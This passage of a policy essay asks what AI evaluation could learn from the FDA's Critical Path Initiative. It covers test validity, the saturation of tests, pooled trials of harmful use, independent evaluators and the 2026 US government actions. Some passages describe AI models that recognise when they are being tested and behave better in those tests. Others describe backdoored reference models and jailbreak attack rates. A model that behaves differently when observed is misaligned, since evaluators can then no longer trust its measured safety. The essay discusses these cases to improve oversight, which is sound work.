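The House committee's bill shows that Congress can fund measurement without giving the center power to make or enforce rules, and without making testing agreements mandatory. The bill also bars every level of government from using what a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activities. That protection might solve a problem that held back the FDA's tools, since drug companies feared that results from an experimental marker would count against their drug. But if a developer's confidential data revealed a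 serious danger, the government would need other evidence before it could regulate those activities.

Some opponents of licensing accept this kind of programme. Out of Control's newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow FDA approvals have caused many deaths and that drug-style approval could take longer than a model's useful life. It says the government can still support voluntary testing, standards and information-sharing, but it doesn't name a sum. It also asks what "safety" would mean in a rule requiring proof that models are safe, and who would define it. That is a good objection to writing such a rule today, and also a reason to fund research on measurement.

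On the other side, Sexton wants mandatory vetting and at least $100 million a year for CAISI. He reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called for the same amount. People can therefore agree on the budget while disagreeing about what the government should do with the evaluation results. But the two questions are linked, because a good public test makes a licensing law easier to write, which gives opponents of licensing a reason to be wary of funding one.

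The FDA's history is a limited guide for an AI programme. The agency had been approving drugs for decades before it launched the Critical Path Initiative, so developers already had a strong reason to care which tests it accepted. An AI programme that came before any licensing law would have to attract users by being useful.

### What an AI opportunities list might contain

The FDA turned its general complaint into 76 projects. The list below sketches a short equivalent for AI. Its topics come from the proposals above, but some of the suggested products are extrapolated from the FDA's tools.

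- **Test validity.** Find out which test scores predict how models perform on real tasks, a priority for the proposed national laboratory. Researchers could adapt the FDA's steps for biomarkers, starting with existing scores and records of what the models later did.
- **Full ability.** Develop standard methods for getting a model's best performance out of it, and for checking whether it failed because the question was flawed.
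- **Trials of harmful use.** Measure whether people with access to a model do better at steps towards causing harm than people without it.
- **Hidden behaviour.** Build reference models with known backdoors, meaning secret triggers that change what a model does. Laboratories could try their detection methods on these, much as they used the FDA's reference standard for adenovirus vectors.
- **Protected questions.** Maintain a secret, regularly renewed pool of difficult questions, with public rules for how experts write and check them.
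- **Uncertainty.** Release software that separates the variation between tasks, graders and repeated runs, as the FDA's imaging software did for patients and readers.

The second project matters because a simple test can badly understate what a model can do. The Institute for Progress points out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work, so testers have to experiment to find the best arrangement. Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model completes a hacking task in 2 percent of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

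$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Two testers who report attack success rates of 2 percent and 64 percent for the same model may both be right, because they may have allowed different numbers of attempts, tools or budgets. A shared standard would set these conditions to match a realistic attacker, much as a context of use specifies how a biomarker is to be used.

Trials of harmful use would gain most from pooling. Suppose that 10 percent of people can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without AI, and that access to a model raises this to 20 percent. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four developers running separate trials would need about 1,600 people in total. With a common protocol and one shared control group, they would need about 1,000, and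 the results for the four models would be directly comparable. The developers would need to have their models ready at about the same time. This shared design is close to the one the FDA proposed for digital mammography.

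## Where the comparison may fail

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the Critical Path Initiative with AI evaluation. Critics have mostly objected to a broader proposal, an "FDA for AI" that would approve models before release. Some of their objections also apply to a programme that only funds better tests, because the initiative built its tools for companies that already needed FDA approval.

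### Who has to use the tests

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over which drugs can enter the market, and notes that AI companies faced no comparable control. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a political scientist who has long studied the FDA, explains that this control leads companies to run more experiments, because the regulator probably sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. Companies also have a reason to cooperate with the agency even when their current products are selling well, because they will need its approval for future drugs.

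The FDA loses much of this leverage once a drug is on the market. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. This suggests that AI developers may not hand over evidence simply because a public body asks for it.

The legal position of American AI developers became much less clear in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order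 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The ban covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company shut the models off for everyone. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

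The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has licensing in practice, though no statute authorizes it. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description.

Developers therefore have a reason to submit their models, but little reason to adopt any particular test. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August without publishing it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so these are not independent accounts.) An unpublished standard gives most developers none of the advance assurance that makes a qualified drug tool valuable. Earlier testing had not protected Fable either. Digital Watch's *Anthropic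 forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports Anthropic's statement that the US government, the British institute and outside organisations had all tested the model before launch, and that none had found a way to defeat its safeguards broadly.

Still, the episode created demand for one shared test. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was and had no common scale for judging it. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks.

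Some laws now create demand more directly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but does not define those methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut is piloting a milder incentive, under which companies that pass a voluntary check can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

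Illinois, where audits begin in 2028, could help show how much legal authority matters. If developers adopt publicly funded methods before then, useful tests can attract users without a legal requirement. If they wait until the audits begin, a programme without a legal requirement will probably produce tests that few developers use.

Regulatory authority will probably stay weakest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. But public testers don't need a developer's permission to examine these models, so a measurement programme could do useful work even where regulation is hard.

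### Tests that wear out

The FDA's process for qualifying biomarkers would be far too slow for most AI tests. Collins and colleagues found median times of 6, 32 and 14 months for the first three steps. These add up to 52 months, but the total is only an illustration because the medians come from different sets of projects. It also leaves out the last step, the full package of evidence.

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. If Epoch had started a 52-month qualification process at launch, the test would have become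 saturated more than three years before the process ended. A regulator would have to qualify such a test within seven months to leave even half of the 14 months before saturation for use.

Harder questions help less than one might expect. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known coding benchmark, that leading models should score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new test. FrontierMath Tier 4 started within that range.

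AIM-NASH, one of the FDA's newest tools, is an AI system that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Several experts normally read each biopsy, which takes time, and their scores vary. The software scores the fat, inflammation and scarring in an image, and a pathologist accepts or rejects the result. The FDA (2025) qualified it in December 2025 because pathologists who used it agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

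The FDA took more than five years to reach its decision on the AI tool for measuring steatohepatitis, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. Michael Montalto blamed a lack of dedicated staff and uncertainty about what validation the agency would accept. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, said AI submissions went from the drug centre to the device centre and back. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) records that European regulators adopted their decision on the same tool in February, more than nine months before the FDA. So at least some of the delay was probably administrative, and a new AI programme need not repeat it.

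A programme could also fund methods that outlast any one set of questions. The statistical methods FDA scientists developed for comparing image readers apply to new scanners as well as old ones. Likewise, a trial that compares people with and without a model's help can use the same design for each new model, with harder tasks when necessary.

Fakhouri has proposed that the FDA qualify a biomarker method once it has been shown to measure its target accurately, and leave others to establish what the measurement means for particular patients. An AI evaluation body could similarly approve a procedure for writing, protecting and scoring questions, then replace the questions as often as necessary without approving the procedure again.

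This reply depends on methods staying reliable as models change. Researchers could check this by applying one method, unchanged, to several generations of models and comparing its predictions with how the models later performed in use. If the method had to be validated again for each generation, the programme would have permanent running costs, like a weather service, whereas the Critical Path Initiative was meant to build tools once.

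Some saturated tests have served their purpose. If a test is meant to show whether any model can carry out a particular kind of attack, it has done so once the first model passes. Officials then need a different test to check whether the model's safeguards hold.

### Outcomes to check against

A method can measure something precisely without predicting anything that matters. Researchers can check a kidney marker against the condition of the kidneys, and a mammogram against whether the woman turns out to have cancer. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models. To estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 60 models they already knew were dangerous. They have no cases of the worst harms people fear, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

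The comparison may fail because AI may not meet the conditions that, in Carpenter's account, make approval regulation work for drugs. A drug regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it. It can tell when a company is developing a drug and running experiments, and it sees the results. It also knows roughly what can go wrong, so it can count the cases and estimate their probability. All of this is easier when the number of firms is manageable.

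AI meets some of these conditions. A few companies lead the field, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it. The product is harder to define, because people can modify a released model cheaply and each variant might need its own test. Harms are harder still. Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

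$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Y_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events so far and $Y_i$ is the cost of each one. Insurers can estimate both for hurricanes from long records. Catastrophic AI risks have no such record, and we can't assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Carpenter suggests describing harms in detail before they happen, as military planners do in war games. He also warns that a frightening scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rules.

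For its memo *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the AI Now Institute consulted experts on drugs, law and AI, who did not always agree. The institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications, where testers know what the product is for. For general-purpose models, it calls identifying all possible harms in advance "potentially intractable" and suggests learning from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. Carpenter also considers financial stress tests, but knows of no regulator that requires one before a product's release.

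The liver-biopsy tool fits the institute's view well because it does one job, which pathologists can also do for comparison. Even so, the FDA judged the tool by its agreement with experts, not by whether its scores predicted patients' health.

Drug harms were not always countable either. Carpenter estimates that medicine took a century or more to learn most of what can go wrong with most drugs, and pharmacology began with descriptions of poisonings. On this view, the lack of countable AI harms is a reason to fund the groundwork, but also to expect slow results.

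Some AI failures are already common enough to measure. Carpenter cites research in which one model found jailbreaks in another, often in fewer than twenty attempts. But a jailbreak rate is a kind of surrogate endpoint, useful only if it predicts real misuse. Doctors could check the surrogate endpoints for HIV drugs because they could see which patients fell ill.

Models also create a problem that kidneys do not, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share $h$ of ordinary cases, but recognises a share $r$ of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

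$$h(1-r)$$

If a model normally misbehaves 5 percent of the time, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that estimate but leave it ten times too low.

For common harms, evaluators could check their tests by recording predictions before a model's release and comparing them with later incidents. For rare harms, they could try the tests on reference models with planted backdoors. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar check on evaluators' skill, borrowed from forensic laboratories, that mixes simulated cases with real work. Bad results on planted behaviour would be a clear warning, though good results might not carry over to behaviour that emerges in training.

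Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists and to be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. That would stop people from treating a weak test as proof of safety, much as a narrow context of use limits what a company can claim from a biomarker.

### Industry as a partner

The FDA launched the initiative to get good products to patients faster, and it treated companies as partners. Partnership is riskier for an AI evaluation programme, which may have to tell the government that a product is too dangerous to release.

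Congress had a similar worry about the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which it created in 2007 to promote the Critical Path Initiative. That December, Congress passed a spending bill that barred the FDA from transferring money to the foundation, according to FDAnews' *Appropriations Bill Bans Funds for Reagan-Udall Foundation* (2007). Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the FDA, had warned that nothing limited the drug industry's influence over the foundation, and that the foundation might endorse approvals based on lower standards. Peter Pitts, the president of the Center for Medicine in the Public Interest, called the accusation "absurd". But his reply didn't address the whole problem, because companies can influence which questions a foundation studies without wanting lower standards.

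The same bill increased the initiative's own budget, so Congress objected to the intermediary, not the research. Without FDA money, the foundation presumably had to rely more on private donors, an awkward side effect of the ban.

The FDA's later caution about the questionnaires and kidney markers does little to support DeLauro's fear about standards. But the FDA is a regulator with its own authority to make such decisions, and most proposals for AI do not yet specify who would have that authority.

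Many lawmakers now favour independent verification organizations, which would be approved bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe several versions:

| Measure | Status | Evaluation of developers | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | enacted, September 2026 | voluntary | a state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | enacted, May 2026 | voluntary pilot | a state agency |
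| Illinois SB 315 | enacted, July 2026 | required yearly from 2028 | not specified |
| Ohio HB 628 | introduced, December 2025 | voluntary | the state attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | federal draft, June 2026 | twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | introduced, July 2026 | required twice a year | the Commerce Department |

Approving evaluators does not make them independent if developers still choose and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but disputes soon followed over what the evaluators could publish.

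Kalkar and colleagues would instead require developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would govern the fund, and evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from compulsory funding, but the separation they propose is sensible regardless of who benefits.

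Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews as a model. But the AI Now Institute argues that these fees weaken the FDA and give industry leverage, because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. The Health Effects Institute, another of Kalkar and colleagues' examples, may be a better guide. It studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, but keeps the committees that oversee and review its research separate from its sponsors.

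The common fund also complicates the case for taxpayer money. Part of it would pay for reusable methods that everyone could use on equal terms, which is close to what the FDA wanted in 2004. Compulsory fees would stop companies from waiting for a rival to pay, so the fact that shared tests help everyone is not enough reason for taxpayers to fund them. But compulsory fees need legislation, and until it passes, the alternatives are public money and voluntary contributions from the companies being tested.

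A fairly simple experiment could show how much evaluators' independence from developers matters. Two sets of evaluators would test the same models with equal access and time, one set chosen by the developers and the other assigned at random from a qualified pool. If the assigned evaluators reported many more serious flaws, a programme built on partnership with developers would need much stronger safeguards than the Critical Path Initiative had.
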